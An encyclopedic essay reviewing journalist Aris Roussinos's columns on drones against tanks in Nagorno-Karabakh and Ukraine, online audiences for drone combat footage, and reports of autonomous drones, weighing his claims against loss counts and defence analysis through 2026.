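# Aris Roussinos on drones, automation and attrition in the Ukraine war

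## Roussinos's reporting career and writing on war

Aris Roussinos is a British and Greek journalist who covered wars in the Middle East and Africa in the 2010s and now writes a column for UnHerd, a British online magazine of politics and culture. Since 2020, a small part of that column has dealt with how armies fight: whether tanks are still worth using now that armies have drones (uncrewed aircraft), how drone footage affects viewers, and whether Britain has the factories and soldiers for a long land war. His main example is the war in Ukraine, which began with Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

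### Reporting from the Middle East, Africa and Ukraine

Roussinos came to the subject as a reporter. Wikipedia's *Aris Roussinos* lists a degree in anthropology from Durham, a master's in the same field from Oxford and some training as an army officer. It says that from the Arab Spring onwards he worked in Libya and Syria, where he travelled with anti-government fighters, and in Mali, Sudan, South Sudan and Lebanon. He made his name at Vice News, the news arm of the New York media company Vice. In "My part in Vice's downfall", Roussinos (2023) recalls joining as "a green 31-year-old reporter" who had already covered the Libyan war and the Tunisian revolution and had spent months with tribal rebels in Sudan.

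In seven years at Vice, he followed the Malian army into battle against jihadist rebels, watched the Egyptian coup from the Islamist side and returned to Syria many times, tracking Isis from its early rise to its defeat in the desert. He won an Emmy, and his film *Ground Zero Mali: The Battle of Gao* won the 2013 Rory Peck Award for News, a prize for freelance camerawork. His book *Rebels*, about life among insurgents, came out in 2014.

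The Vice essay is mostly about the economics of television news, but it also explains where his interest in battlefield footage comes from. Producers prized combat film, and reporters competed to get closest to the fighting. Roussinos defends this as a way of getting young viewers to sit through serious reporting on, say, the courts that Syrian rebels ran. He also watched Isis borrow Vice's method of cutting high-quality film to music. Isis used extracts from his films in two of its videos, and a third includes footage of its fighters shooting at his car. He had made combat footage for a living, and seen an armed group learn from it, before he wrote with disgust about clips of soldiers dying in Ukraine.

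He also reported from Ukraine in June 2022, when he went to the Donbas, the eastern industrial region where Russia was then concentrating its attack. UnHerd (2022) described the trip as a fortnight at the front with Right Sector, a nationalist militia that the Ukrainian army had just absorbed. In his own report, Roussinos (2022) says he spent a week with one platoon near the town of Bakhmut. He also describes the group's rear base in central Ukraine, so the two figures need not conflict.

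That report contains his closest observation of drones in use. The platoon hid its car from Russian drones under an oak, then joined a mortar team that had been watching a Russian position about a kilometre away with a quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone of the kind hobbyists buy. The team fired a dozen heavy rounds while the drone's operator sat in the grass with a tablet, saw where they landed and called out corrections. Then everyone drove off fast, because Russian shells would soon follow. The platoon commander, who went by "Pedro", estimated that a quadcopter could find a target in 20 minutes and that the Russians could locate a mortar within a couple of minutes of it firing. The drone in this account carries no explosive but makes an old weapon, the mortar, more accurate.

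Afterwards Pedro showed off drone footage of his mortar fire hitting Russian trenches, set to death metal and overlaid with laughing emojis. Roussinos published an essay on such footage eleven months later.

Roussinos was frank that his view of the war was narrow. His hosts were volunteers committed to a cause, and the count of 64 armoured vehicles destroyed in two months is their own. Their billet was so quiet that several complained of boredom. The visit also came early, in 2022, when he saw a war fought mainly with artillery, with drones in support. Soldiers who spoke to LBC, a British radio broadcaster, said Ukraine's rapid expansion of drone warfare came after the battle for Avdiivka in 2024, when American aid had stopped and artillery was short.

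Roussinos's experience therefore makes him most authoritative on irregular fighters, infantry under fire and the making of war films. It gives him no special authority on weapons engineering, military procurement or industrial output, where he relies on other people's work.

### The main texts

Four pieces carry the arguments:

- 1 October 2020. Days after fighting broke out between Azerbaijan and Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region in the South Caucasus, Roussinos asked in UnHerd (2020) what armed drones and anti-tank missiles meant for the future of the tank. He wrote from a distance, using film of the fighting and British defence commentary.
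- 15 May 2023. "How the Ukraine war became a spectator sport", in UnHerd, is about online audiences for drone footage. It draws on clips from Twitter and Reddit, an academic book called *Radical War* and a meeting in Syria with an American volunteer, and it quotes an essay that Roussinos had written before the invasion.
- 1 February 2024. In "Will Britain lose World War Three?", a long report on the state of Britain's armed forces, Roussinos (2024) relies on testimony to the House of Commons Defence Committee, on warnings from General Sir Patrick Sanders, then head of the Army, and on analysts at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London.
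- 22 February 2025. As Washington turned away from Kyiv, Roussinos (2025) attacked British talk of sending troops to police a ceasefire. This is the most polemical of the four. He calls the war one of "industrial capacity and manpower" and states that Ukraine "has lost the war".

War is a minor subject in Roussinos's column. The author page at UnHerd lists some fifty pieces between July 2022 and May 2024, of which three have Ukraine in the title. The archive at RealClearWorld, an American site that collects commentary, continues to November 2025 and is mostly about British politics. Roussinos has not written regularly about the front, and all four texts predate the events of 2026.

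### The war in outline

Ukrainians call the war that began on 24 February 2022 the *velyka viyna*, or "big war", according to the New Statesman's *Reflections on the never-ending war in Ukraine* (2026). Many observers expected it to last days. Ukraine held Kyiv, Russia pulled back from the north, and by early summer the Russian army was advancing slowly in the Donbas behind massed artillery. Roussinos saw this phase, when President Zelensky was putting Ukrainian losses at up to 200 dead and 500 wounded a day. In the autumn Ukraine recovered a good deal of territory in the north-east and south.

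In June 2023 Ukraine tried to repeat that success with a counteroffensive in the south, aiming to reach the Sea of Azov and split the Russian forces. Minefields and prepared defences stopped it well short, and by the end of the year Russia was attacking again. Roussinos wrote in February 2024 that Russia had committed 40,000 troops to taking the small town of Avdiivka, which fell later that month. Russia then advanced slowly for two years, with very heavy losses. RUSI's *Four Years On* notes that by January 2026 the war had lasted longer than the Soviet Union's war against Nazi Germany.

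In 2026 the advance slowed further. An analyst interviewed in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* said that Russian combat units were deteriorating and that their once constant pressure on Ukrainian positions had become intermittent. The British journalist Paul Mason reported in The New World that Russia had lost around 120 personnel for each square kilometre gained in 2025, and that Ukrainian estimates put the figure at 316 in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from one of the combatants, and a slower advance would raise it even if casualties stayed the same, but it is consistent with the RUSI analyst's account.

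Ukraine has used long-range drones to attack targets inside Russia. On 20 August 2026 the financier and Kremlin critic Browder (2026), in *Putin’s Red Lines Are Written in Disappearing Ink*, described a fresh wave of attacks on oil refineries, coal depots and military logistics, and noted that Ukraine was now using British drones for such strikes. The importance of the strikes is disputed. According to a sceptical assessment published by UnHerd in 2026, they had cut oil production and caused fuel shortages across Russia but were unlikely to change the war's course. It cited the International Monetary Fund's decision to raise its forecast for Russian growth that year to 1.1%, largely because the Iran war had pushed up oil prices. In the second half of 2026 the invasion was stalled, with heavy losses and no settlement.

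### Drones, jamming and attrition

"Drone" covers machines that have little in common except that they carry no pilot. The Turkish Bayraktar, which prompted the 2020 column, is a small aeroplane that fires guided munitions and returns to base. Quadcopters spot targets for artillery or drop grenades. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is small and cheap, and its pilot steers it through its onboard camera, often into the target with an explosive attached. A loitering munition, such as the Russian Lancet, circles until it or its operator finds a target, then dives on it. The drones that reach Russian refineries are more like slow, inexpensive cruise missiles.

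FPV drones and quadcopters have done most to change the front line, creating a kill zone on both sides where drones can find and strike almost anything that moves. Small Wars Journal's *Of Microchips and Mud* (2026), summarising a Sky News report from the Donbas, describes soldiers advancing on foot, stopping to check handheld drone detectors and shooting at drones overhead. The political scientist Shekhovtsov, in *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, attributes 70 to 80% of casualties on both sides to drones. He also explains that the front moves so little because constant observation makes both armies attack in small groups, which can rarely turn a gap in the line into a breakthrough.

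Drones also threaten supply roads. In July 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported that Russian drones threatened every road into the Donbas towns of Kostyantynivka and Pokrovsk, while Ukrainian crews hung nets over the highways to catch them.

The main defence, besides nets, is electronic warfare, which jams or deceives the radio and navigation signals that drones and other weapons depend on. An FPV drone that loses its radio link usually misses. One Ukrainian soldier told LBC that a tank with a jammer and a metal cage takes six to eight drones to disable, at least double the usual number. Both sides have responded with fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable back to the pilot and so have no radio link to jam.

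Software offers another way round jamming, with varying degrees of autonomy. A person flies most FPV drones the whole way. A semi-autonomous weapon automates some steps after a human has chosen the target, such as holding the drone's course over the last few hundred metres when the signal drops. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. The "algorithm-assisted targeting" that Small Wars Journal mentions in Ukrainian command posts need not be either of these, since a program can help an officer pick out a vehicle on a video feed and leave the officer to decide whether to fire. Roussinos has used the word "semi-autonomous", but loosely, for the combination of drone, camera and people sharing the film online. None of the arguments in his four main texts depends on autonomous weapons.

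His argument depends far more on attrition, which means fighting to wear down the enemy's men and equipment faster than they can be replaced. Success in such a war depends on the balance between losses and replacements, and ground gained is a poor measure of it. Mason's most important claim may therefore be that Russia in 2026 was, for the first time, losing more soldiers than it could recruit. Replacing equipment depends on industrial mass, the capacity to make weapons and ammunition in the quantities a long war consumes. In 2022 a company commander called "Tuman", a veteran of the French Foreign Legion, told Roussinos that there was a total disparity in materiel and that his men could only slow the Russians down.

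Cheap drones complicate that arithmetic, because a country short of shells may still be able to build drones by the hundred thousand. The Australian Army Research Centre now treats how fast a country can design, make, adapt and counter drones as a core part of fighting power. In Ukraine, FPV pilots work within reach of enemy fire and each side hunts the other's pilots, so the Centre's claim that drones kill at no risk to the operator is too strong there.

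The analyst in the RUSI interview attributed only part of Ukraine's better results in 2026 to drones, and much more to coordinating them with infantry and artillery. This is an example of combined arms, the coordinated use of infantry, armour, artillery, aircraft and drones so that each covers the others' weaknesses. A drone can stop an assault in the open, for example, but it cannot hold a village.

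## Drones against tanks: the lesson of Nagorno-Karabakh

Roussinos published his column on the tank on the fifth day of the second war over Nagorno-Karabakh. The region lies inside Azerbaijan, but most of its people were Armenian, and Armenian forces had held it and seven surrounding districts since 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. Under the ceasefire that Russia brokered 44 days later, Azerbaijan regained about two-thirds of the land it had lost in the 1990s.

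### The argument of October 2020

In UnHerd, Roussinos begins by comparing the Karabakh war to the Boer and Balkan wars, which preceded the First World War, and the Spanish Civil War, which preceded the Second. Each gave outsiders an early look at how the larger war would go. Britain was then reviewing its defences, after decades of failing to replace its ageing armoured vehicles, and Roussinos thought its planners should be watching the Caucasus.

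Turkey's Bayraktar drone had destroyed armour in Syria and Libya, and Azerbaijan was now using it to do the same in Karabakh. Roussinos concludes from this that tanks look "fatally vulnerable" to attack from above unless their own side has total control of the skies. Azerbaijan was losing tanks too, because dug-in Armenian troops were knocking them out at long range with guided missiles.

Roussinos answers the question of whether the tank is dead with "Probably not, at least, not yet", because nothing else comes close to it for taking and holding ground. But a future war would probably be carnage for an armoured force, and the losses might be more than Britain, with its small army, could bear economically or politically.

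The first step of Roussinos's argument is its weak point. The Boer War and the Spanish Civil War stand out from many other small wars in hindsight, and he doesn't explain how to tell which features of Karabakh would carry over to a bigger war.

### How the losses were counted

The Bayraktar TB2 is a slow aircraft with a wingspan larger than an F-16's. It can circle for hours and drop small laser-guided bombs from eight to ten kilometres away. Its attraction is its low price. Whelan, in *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War*, an article for the Royal Air Force's journal, notes that Poland agreed to pay $67 million for six, including ground stations, weapons and training, while Australia's deal for 12 American MQ-9Bs came to $1.6 billion. That is about $11 million per aircraft for Poland and $133 million for Australia.

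Most of the loss figures in this debate come from Oryx, an independent team that lists a vehicle only if a photograph or video shows it. For the whole war, Oryx (2020) lists 255 Armenian tank losses (146 destroyed, six damaged, 103 captured) and 62 Azerbaijani ones. Adding up the entries gives about 85 Armenian tanks destroyed by Bayraktars, 13 by loitering munitions and 23 by Spike anti-tank missiles, with no cause stated for most of the rest. Drones therefore account for about two-thirds of the tanks destroyed but under 40% of the tanks lost, because Azerbaijani soldiers captured so many.

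These numbers are uncertain because drones film their own strikes and Azerbaijan released footage only of hits, whereas a tank destroyed by a shell may have left no film. Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, adds that Bayraktars often filmed attacks by other drones, so loitering munitions may have made some of the kills credited to Bayraktars. However, Azerbaijan may not have published every success. Sources also disagree on how many of its six modern Tor air-defence launchers Armenia lost: Hecht says one, Oryx lists two, and a former Armenian commander said four.

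Hecht found 563 confirmed drone kills, or 13 a day. If drones accounted for the same share of all the kills Azerbaijan's president claimed, the figure would be 22 a day. Only 22% of the filmed drone kills were tanks or other armoured fighting vehicles, while 38% were artillery and 28% were trucks. The drones mostly hit guns, reserves and supplies behind the front.

### The case against a drone revolution

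Critics of the drone story begin with Armenia's air defences, which were numerous but old. According to Hecht, the Strela-10 and Osa had a shorter range than the Bayraktar's weapons, and the Kub, Krug and S-300 were designed to find bigger, faster aircraft. Hecht considers only the Tor a real threat, and six of them could not cover a mountainous front. Whelan points out that the launchers could not share information about targets, which let Azerbaijan destroy them one at a time. Armenia was still buying more Osas from Jordan in January 2020.

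Azerbaijan had been preparing since the mid-2000s, spending billions of its oil and gas money on heavy weapons, aircraft and drones, and in 2020 it ran an air campaign that was in most respects ordinary. It sent old An-2 biplanes over the front without pilots to bait Armenian crews into switching on their radars. Turkish equipment reportedly jammed those radars while drones and artillery destroyed the launchers. Turkish F-16s were parked in plain view on Azerbaijani airfields, and Armenia never sent up its new Su-30 fighters, which could have shot the Bayraktars down. The former commander, quoted in The National's *Azerbaijan fixes up captured Armenian tanks from Nagorno-Karabakh war*, said that Armenia lost half its anti-aircraft resources on the first morning. On this reading, the Bayraktar was a cheap substitute for an air force, and Armenian tanks suffered the losses that tanks usually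 suffer when the enemy controls the air.

The drones did not make the ground war easy either. Azerbaijan admitted to at least 2,900 dead, against almost 4,000 Armenians dead and missing. Anglim (2021), in *Azerbaijan's Victory*, describes how lightly armed Azerbaijani special forces came through the mountains behind the decisive town, Shusha, and took it in overcast weather that limited drone flights. Shusha is an awkward case for Roussinos too, since tanks did not take it either.

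Calcara et al. (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Karabakh and concluded that drones are vulnerable to attack, need expensive support and trained operators, and are much less effective when an enemy hides its forces. According to EVN Report, an Armenian magazine, Turkey reportedly lost at least 16 Bayraktars in Libya in 2020 alone, compared with about two over Karabakh.

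This is a largely convincing explanation of why Azerbaijan won, but a weaker objection to Roussinos, who never called the drones a revolution (his word was "interregnum") and had made control of the skies a condition of his claim. How a better army would have fared remains in dispute. Anglim expects NATO and Russian formations to cope better because they have better air defences, and he blames Armenian crews for parking in the open. Hecht doubts that good fieldcraft would have saved them, since the ground was mostly bare and the drones' cameras found vehicles under nets and in woods. Anglim also cites two analysts, Michael Kofman and Jack Watling, who thought Western armour would be just as exposed on the move. Watling proposed keeping tanks but moving them in dispersed groups that come together only to attack.

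Karabakh is poor support for Roussinos's argument about the politics of losses. Azerbaijan lost at least 62 tanks and nearly 3,000 soldiers in six weeks, and it held a victory parade. Anglim attributes this to how intensely both countries cared about the territory. Britain's ability to bear such losses would depend on what it was fighting for, which Roussinos does not discuss.

### From the Bayraktar to the FPV drone

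Ukraine flew Bayraktars from the first day of the 2022 invasion, and for some weeks the footage looked like that from Karabakh. Whelan attributes this to Russian disorganisation. Once the Russians had organised their air defences, Ukraine's confirmed Bayraktar losses rose sharply. By 2025, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones and the End of the Fog of War?*, the Bayraktar had almost disappeared from the front and mostly did surveillance from beyond the reach of Russian missiles.

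The bombs' range keeps a Bayraktar clear of most short-range defences, but a large, slow aircraft that circles for hours is an easy target for a longer-range system able to track it. In 2020, RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* called jamming the radio link the easiest way to bring one down, though doing so reveals where the jammer is. There was already some evidence for this, as several Bayraktars had reportedly fallen out of the sky that October near a Russian base in Armenia that had a powerful jammer. A Bayraktar costs up to $5 million, and to break even at that price, it has to destroy three $2 million tanks before it is shot down.

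FPV drones achieved a similar result in a different way. They fly low, over short distances, and are not expected to return. Fighters and long-range missiles, which armies normally use to control the air, do little against them. Whelan borrows the term "air littoral" for the airspace below about 10,000 feet. A force can dominate the air above that height and still lose tanks to drones flying below it. Roussinos's condition therefore understated what tanks needed, since control of the skies in the usual sense would not have been enough.

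The Week's *Death from above*, from July 2025, compares a $400 drone with a $2 million tank, a ratio of 5,000 to one. That comparison assumes the first drone gets through and destroys the tank. The same article says that by the end of 2024 jamming was stopping about 75% of radio-controlled drones, so on average only one in four would arrive. The soldier who told LBC that a caged tank with a jammer takes six to eight drones may have meant launches, but the assumption least favourable to the drone is that he meant eight hits.

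| Assumption | Drones launched | Cost of drones | Price of tank divided by cost of drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drone succeeds | 1 | $400 | 5,000 |
| 75% jammed, one hit needed | 4 | $1,600 | 1,250 |
| 75% jammed, eight hits needed | 32 | $12,800 | 156 |
| As above, and half the rest miss | 64 | $25,600 | 78 |

Even in the worst case, the tank costs 78 times as much as the drones. If the target is an old T-62 worth a tenth of the assumed price, the ratio is still about eight. The true advantage is smaller, because these figures exclude the pilots, the reconnaissance drones that find the target and the many FPVs used for other purposes. They also exclude the value of what the tank achieves before it is hit, and a commander might gladly trade a $2 million tank for an important village.

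### Tank losses in 2025 and 2026

Russia also lost tanks for reasons other than drones, especially early in the war. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian tank losses in Ukraine hit 1000*, crews had abandoned 34% of the tanks in Oryx's count when it passed 1,000 in 2022, and one analyst blamed poor planning and logistics. Portable anti-tank missiles had destroyed many others north of Kyiv.

Goncharova (2025) reported in *Russia lost over 20,000 units of military equipment since Feb. 24, 2022* that Oryx had counted 3,704 Russian tank losses by late January 2025. The count had reached 4,030 by 1 June, which the U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* compares with the 2,800 to 3,330 working tanks Russia had before the invasion. In mid-2026 the continually updated list by Janovsky, Naalsio and colleagues (2022) had 4,407: 3,310 destroyed, 164 damaged, 395 abandoned and 538 captured. Oryx's *Attack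 on Europe* (2022) listed 1,440 Ukrainian tank losses. Russia's photographed losses thus slowed from nearly 80 a month in early 2025 to about 30 a month over the following year.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (2026) puts Russian losses at 12,507 tanks, nearly three times the Oryx count. Oryx's count is a minimum because it misses any tank that nobody filmed. The ministry's number is one combatant's estimate of its enemy's losses, and a tank that the Russians recover and lose again could appear in it twice. The true figure probably lies between the two. The two kinds of count also show different trends. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Destroys 1,000 Russian Tanks in 2026* gives an official tally of 1,004 for the year to November, or more than 90 a month, and the ministry claimed 14 for 24 November alone. Online.UA's *The era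 of Russian tanks is finally coming to an end* reports that Richard Vereker, an analyst who works from published images, found 14 Russian tanks lost in January 2026 and five in February, against 278 in March 2022.

Explanations differ for the fall in photographed Russian tank losses. In June 2025 a Ukrainian outlet announced that Russian tanks had "ceased to exist as a factor" because none fit to fight remained. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Running on empty* (2025) examined that claim the following month. Trench Art's *Russia Parked Its Tanks In 2025* argues instead that Russia was holding its armour back and replacing its losses with new production and old vehicles from storage. Vereker suspected that tactics had changed, and perhaps that there were fewer photographs as attention moved to Iran.

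Evidence from autumn 2026 supports the view that Russia had held tanks back. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Six Eiffel Towers' worth of steel* that an analyst wrote in October that a Russian storage base was filling up again with T-90Ms, Russia's most modern tank in regular use. In November Russia stepped up its armoured attacks in the Donbas, taking advantage of fog, wind and rain that hamper drones (Militarnyi, *Russia Intensifies Offensive on Donbas Fortress Belt, Losing More Equipment*, 2026).

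### Obsolete, or dependent on other arms?

Roussinos's prediction of carnage has held up well. By mid-2025 Russia had lost more tanks than it had in working order when it invaded, and it could continue only by drawing on Cold War stocks. An army without such stocks would have run out of tanks, which supports the economic half of his warning to Britain. He was less accurate about the weapon. The Bayraktar became much less effective within months against a capable opponent, largely as critics of the Karabakh lesson would have expected, and he had not mentioned the type of drone that did most to stop armoured assaults.

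His claim that nothing takes ground as well as a tank has been tested hardest. Trench Art's main finding is that Russia gained 30% more ground in the year it held back its tanks. Infantry on foot and on motorbikes can evidently do part of the job, but they advanced slowly, with the heavy losses that Mason reported, and made no breakthrough. Russia was losing soldiers to save armour, which is weak evidence that it had found a better way to take ground.

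The tank looks dependent on other arms, but "only dependent" understates the problem, because in Ukraine those arms can seldom protect it adequately. On 13 November 2026 Russia sent three tanks, three infantry fighting vehicles and more than ten light vehicles towards the village of Hruzke. Some of the armour got close to the Ukrainian line, but the infantry had dismounted several kilometres short of it, and the attack failed.

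## Drone footage, its audience and automated weapons in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine attack soldiers on foot as well as tanks, and they film the attacks. In May 2023, two and a half years after his column on armour, Roussinos wrote about the people who watch this footage.

### The essay of May 2023

In UnHerd, Roussinos describes the cheap consumer drones that both armies fly over the trenches to find targets. Crews also rig them to drop grenades, so a pilot can pick out one soldier, chase him and kill him. Roussinos traces this method to Isis in Syria and Iraq. He thinks the war must hold the record for individual deaths caught on camera. He puts the dead at over 100,000 on each side but gives no source, and a reader complained in the comments that nobody agreed on the figure.

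Roussinos is most disturbed by where the footage places the viewer. The drone hovers close by, and the soldier looks up into the lens in his last seconds while the person at home looks down at him. "You are the drone", Roussinos writes. People shared such clips with jokes on Twitter and on a Reddit forum called DronedOrc ("orc" is a term of abuse for Russian soldiers). Viewers could donate 3D-printed fins for the drones' grenades, inscribed with their own messages, such as "Hope this hurts XO". Roussinos compares this audience to a Roman crowd watching condemned men die.

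Roussinos says he wants Ukraine to win and that it will have to kill thousands of Russian soldiers to do so, but he objects to people enjoying footage of the killing. He also says that the clips "tell you little" about the war and that their propaganda value for Ukraine is doubtful.

In the second half of the essay, which is about America, Roussinos suggests that the purpose of social media may be to create and destroy enemies, and that Americans who watch their opponents get hurt online feel less need to take up arms themselves. His own example fits this poorly, because online politics had drawn an American volunteer he met in Syria into a real war, and the volunteer later went to jail for a social media "call to arms". Two years before the essay, Roussinos had also blamed Twitter for enticing Western recruits to join Isis. Watching may calm some people and recruit others, but he offers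 no evidence about which is more common.

### The "single, integrated weapon system"

The 2023 essay quotes a line Roussinos wrote before the invasion, in which drone, camera and sharer become "a single, integrated weapon system". The line comes from a piece published in UnHerd on 22 March 2021 (Roussinos, 2021). Most of the piece discusses *Surrogate Warfare*, a book by the security scholars Andreas Krieg and Jean-Marc Rickli about how states avoid casualties by leaving the fighting to local militias and weapons that strike from a distance.

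Roussinos applied the idea to social media. He wrote that in Libya and Karabakh, Turkey opened accounts that imitated those of independent online analysts and filled them with footage from its armed drones, which online journalists eagerly shared. Aaron Stein similarly wrote that year in War on the Rocks, an American defence site, that Turkey had "pioneered drone use for the social media age". Roussinos also wrote that Isis had relied on journalists, "including me", to spread its propaganda.

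In the full sentence, Roussinos calls the combination of drone, camera and sharer "a hybrid semi-autonomous proxy". By "semi-autonomous" he means people and machines acting together. People who share a Turkish drone video take no orders from Ankara and may see themselves as neutral analysts, but they still do Turkey's work, much as a militia can serve its sponsor while pursuing its own goals. Roussinos gives no view on artificial intelligence or autonomous weapons in that text or in his four main ones.

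The line also changed meaning between the two essays. In the 2021 essay, a government ran the system and duped people into sharing the footage. By the 2023 essay, the people sharing it were volunteers who had picked a side, and some were paying for parts of the weapon.

### What the footage is worth

Roussinos is right that a single clip of a man dying in a ditch is almost no evidence of who is winning. Stacie Pettyjohn, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Panella (2023) in *The world is watching the war in Ukraine through drones* that the footage online is "cherry-picked" and may not represent the wider battle. *How drones in Ukraine help fuel propaganda and shape perception*, from the Center for Public Integrity, points out that armed forces treat drone video as secret by default, so any release is a deliberate choice. Watching many clips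 may therefore leave a viewer with a less accurate picture of the war than watching none.

Footage is more useful in bulk, and Oryx's lists of lost vehicles and Hecht's count of drone kills in Karabakh both draw on many clips. Neither method works well for the clips of soldiers that Roussinos describes, because soldiers filmed from above are harder to tell apart than vehicles, which have a type and often recognisable damage.

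The drone footage that reaches Twitter is a by-product of directing battles, and it is most useful live, before anyone posts it. Writing in UnHerd two months after Roussinos, Patrikarakos (2023) describes watching a Ukrainian brigade commander direct a battle from a bunker. The commander shouted orders into his phone in front of screens showing live drone video from 20 kilometres of trenches.

The claim about propaganda is harder to settle, partly because Roussinos had written in 2021 as if drone footage were a valuable weapon. Isis certainly thought it was. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage (2020), in *International Affairs*, argue that pictures of the group's drones could reach much further than the drones' military effects, and helped Isis present itself as a state. Vice's *Battlefields in 2020 were testing grounds for new drone warfare* lists propaganda among the lessons of Karabakh.

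The two essays can be reconciled because they discuss different kinds of footage. A Turkish video of an exploding missile launcher advertises a competent army and a good product, but a close-up of a wounded conscript pleading for his life does not, and it may make his countrymen angrier.

Hoskins and Shchelin (2023), in *The War Feed*, describe "Look for Your Own", a channel on Telegram, a messaging app that more than 70% of Ukrainians and 25% of Russians use. Ukraine's interior ministry set up the channel to identify captured and dead Russian soldiers, posted uncensored pictures of bodies and gained three-quarters of a million subscribers. Hoskins and Shchelin say that the ministry hoped to demoralise Russians, who instead decided that state propaganda about Ukrainian hatred had some truth in it. Russian imitators followed, one of which set a 22-second video of bodies, presumably Ukrainian,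 to opera. The post drew 45,200 views.

This supports Roussinos's doubt better than anything in his own essay, although much of the channel's material was not drone footage and public opinion in wartime Russia is hard to measure.

Such footage is used to raise money as well as to demoralise the enemy. Hoskins and Shchelin report that prominent war bloggers on both sides collect donations for front-line regiments, which spend them on anything from uniforms to drones. Russians seemed to use Telegram for this more than Ukrainians did. The fact that a channel posts combat film and collects money doesn't prove that the film brings in the money, but the grenade fins suggest that for some donors it does. Roussinos mentions the fins as a sign of moral decay, but they also contribute a little to Ukraine's war effort.

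Several UnHerd readers objected that none of this was new, citing battle paintings, wartime newsreels, evening news coverage of Vietnam and the bomb-camera videos of the first Gulf War. They are right that the appetite for watching war is old, and Roussinos concedes this by comparing the audience to a Roman crowd.

Footage now reaches the public sooner, though. Hoskins and Shchelin note that soldiers in earlier wars also took trophy pictures of the dead, but a wider public usually saw them only years or decades later. The images are also clearer. *HUNGER* (2025), an article in the journal Media Theory, cites two scholars who find the Ukrainian clips "less abstract and technical" than the washed-out military footage of the past. Viewers can now also pay for a particular grenade and write on it, which newsreel audiences could not do.

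Roussinos relies on *Radical War*, in which Hoskins and Matthew Ford argue that smartphones have erased the line between those who watch a war and those who fight it. In a later article with Shchelin, Hoskins adds that each user now puts together a private version of the war, and that most people rarely look at the worst of it because mainstream news and many platforms still remove it. This is consistent with Roussinos's description of the clip-watchers as a fringe, but harder to reconcile with his closing claim that everyone online is a participant in the war, "willing or not".

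### The kill zone in 2025 and 2026

The drones that Roussinos described in May 2023 mostly threatened men in or near the trenches. That year an FPV drone hit a Ukrainian crew eight kilometres from the front, and the crew's commander says nobody believed him. He told this to reporters from Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, who spent two weeks in the Donbas in late 2025. According to Suspilne's *Killzone Donbas*, the kill zone used to reach 15 kilometres from the front line. Soldiers now put it at 20 to 30 kilometres and think it could soon reach 50.

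In *Is Ukraine the future of war?*, the anthropologist Fedirko (2026) gives a depth of 40 kilometres. The two figures could be compatible if his covers both sides of the front line.

Much of the growth is due to fibre-optic cable, since a reel can easily stretch 25 kilometres, and much of the rest is due to the number of drones. One pilot told Suspilne that 350 Russian FPVs had flown over ten kilometres of highway in one day. Another soldier said that many no longer had a particular target and patrolled until they found one or their batteries ran low.

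This has made it very hard to reach the front. Ukrainian FPV pilots load their equipment onto a small ground robot and walk beside it for the last five to 12 kilometres, which can take from a few hours to three days. Heavy drones built as bombers carry food and water to infantry who may be cut off for months.

Estimates of drones' share of casualties are fairly consistent. Kingston (2025), also in UnHerd, gives 70%, close to Shekhovtsov's 70 to 80%, and Fedirko says drones cause far more casualties than artillery. These percentages describe recent fighting and would be too high for the war as a whole, because artillery caused most of the deaths in 2022. Like the Karabakh counts, they may also overstate the effect of drones.

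Ground robots have also multiplied. Ukrainian forces sent them on more than 24,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, or about 270 a day, according to Perrier (2026), in *WARS ARE HARD TO WIN*. The British politician Tugendhat, in *Drone Wars*, counts more than 70 types in testing, for jobs such as reconnaissance and carrying supplies. The larger of two models that Suspilne saw can haul 300 to 400 kilograms, compared with about 15 for a heavy drone. The robot has no armour, so crews use it to carry the wounded only when nothing else can get through. One man who had lost a leg crawled for a week to reach a robot.

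In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. Birrell (2026), in *The vital lesson Britain must learn from Trump's failure in Iran*, adds that footage appears to show Russian soldiers surrendering to the machines. If the account is accurate, robots can now sometimes take ground, though it is unclear whether they can hold it against a counterattack. Roussinos had thought that nothing took ground as well as a tank.

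### Drones that choose their own targets

A person steers most of these machines by radio, cable or satellite, but some can operate without that link. Gerald Mako writes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that drones flying without constant human contact have become fairly common in Ukraine. Most of these are semi-autonomous in the technical sense, meaning that a person has picked the target and software only finishes the flight. Roussinos uses the term differently.

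Press reports often blur the distinction. In 2026 Ukraine began using a drone called the Hornet against Russian supply convoys, and Dix compared the coverage in *Autonomous AI warfare* (2026). Channel 4 News reported that Hornets flew to a kill zone and struck whatever their software identified as a target. A Ukrainian defence site described guidance that follows the terrain and does not need GPS, while the BBC called the Hornet only an "AI drone". Dix cites France 24 as evidence of full autonomy, but the headline in his reference list includes the words "partially operated by AI".

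Cory Alpert wrote in *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Hornets had struck their targets without human intervention. He also wrote that they were programmed to "lock on to targets", which a drone can do after a person has chosen one. On this evidence, the Hornet resists jamming well and may also be able to choose its own targets.

In January 2026, Bateman and Feldstein (2026) still asked in *Every War Is Now a Drone War* why nobody had seen fully autonomous weapons. Two reports that summer claimed that such weapons had already killed people.

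The first appeared on 10 June, in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who described a test from about two years earlier. In Small Wars Journal's retelling, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar switched to "Terminator mode", cut their communications, searched an area and attacked what they found. According to Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the company later sent piloted drones, which found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

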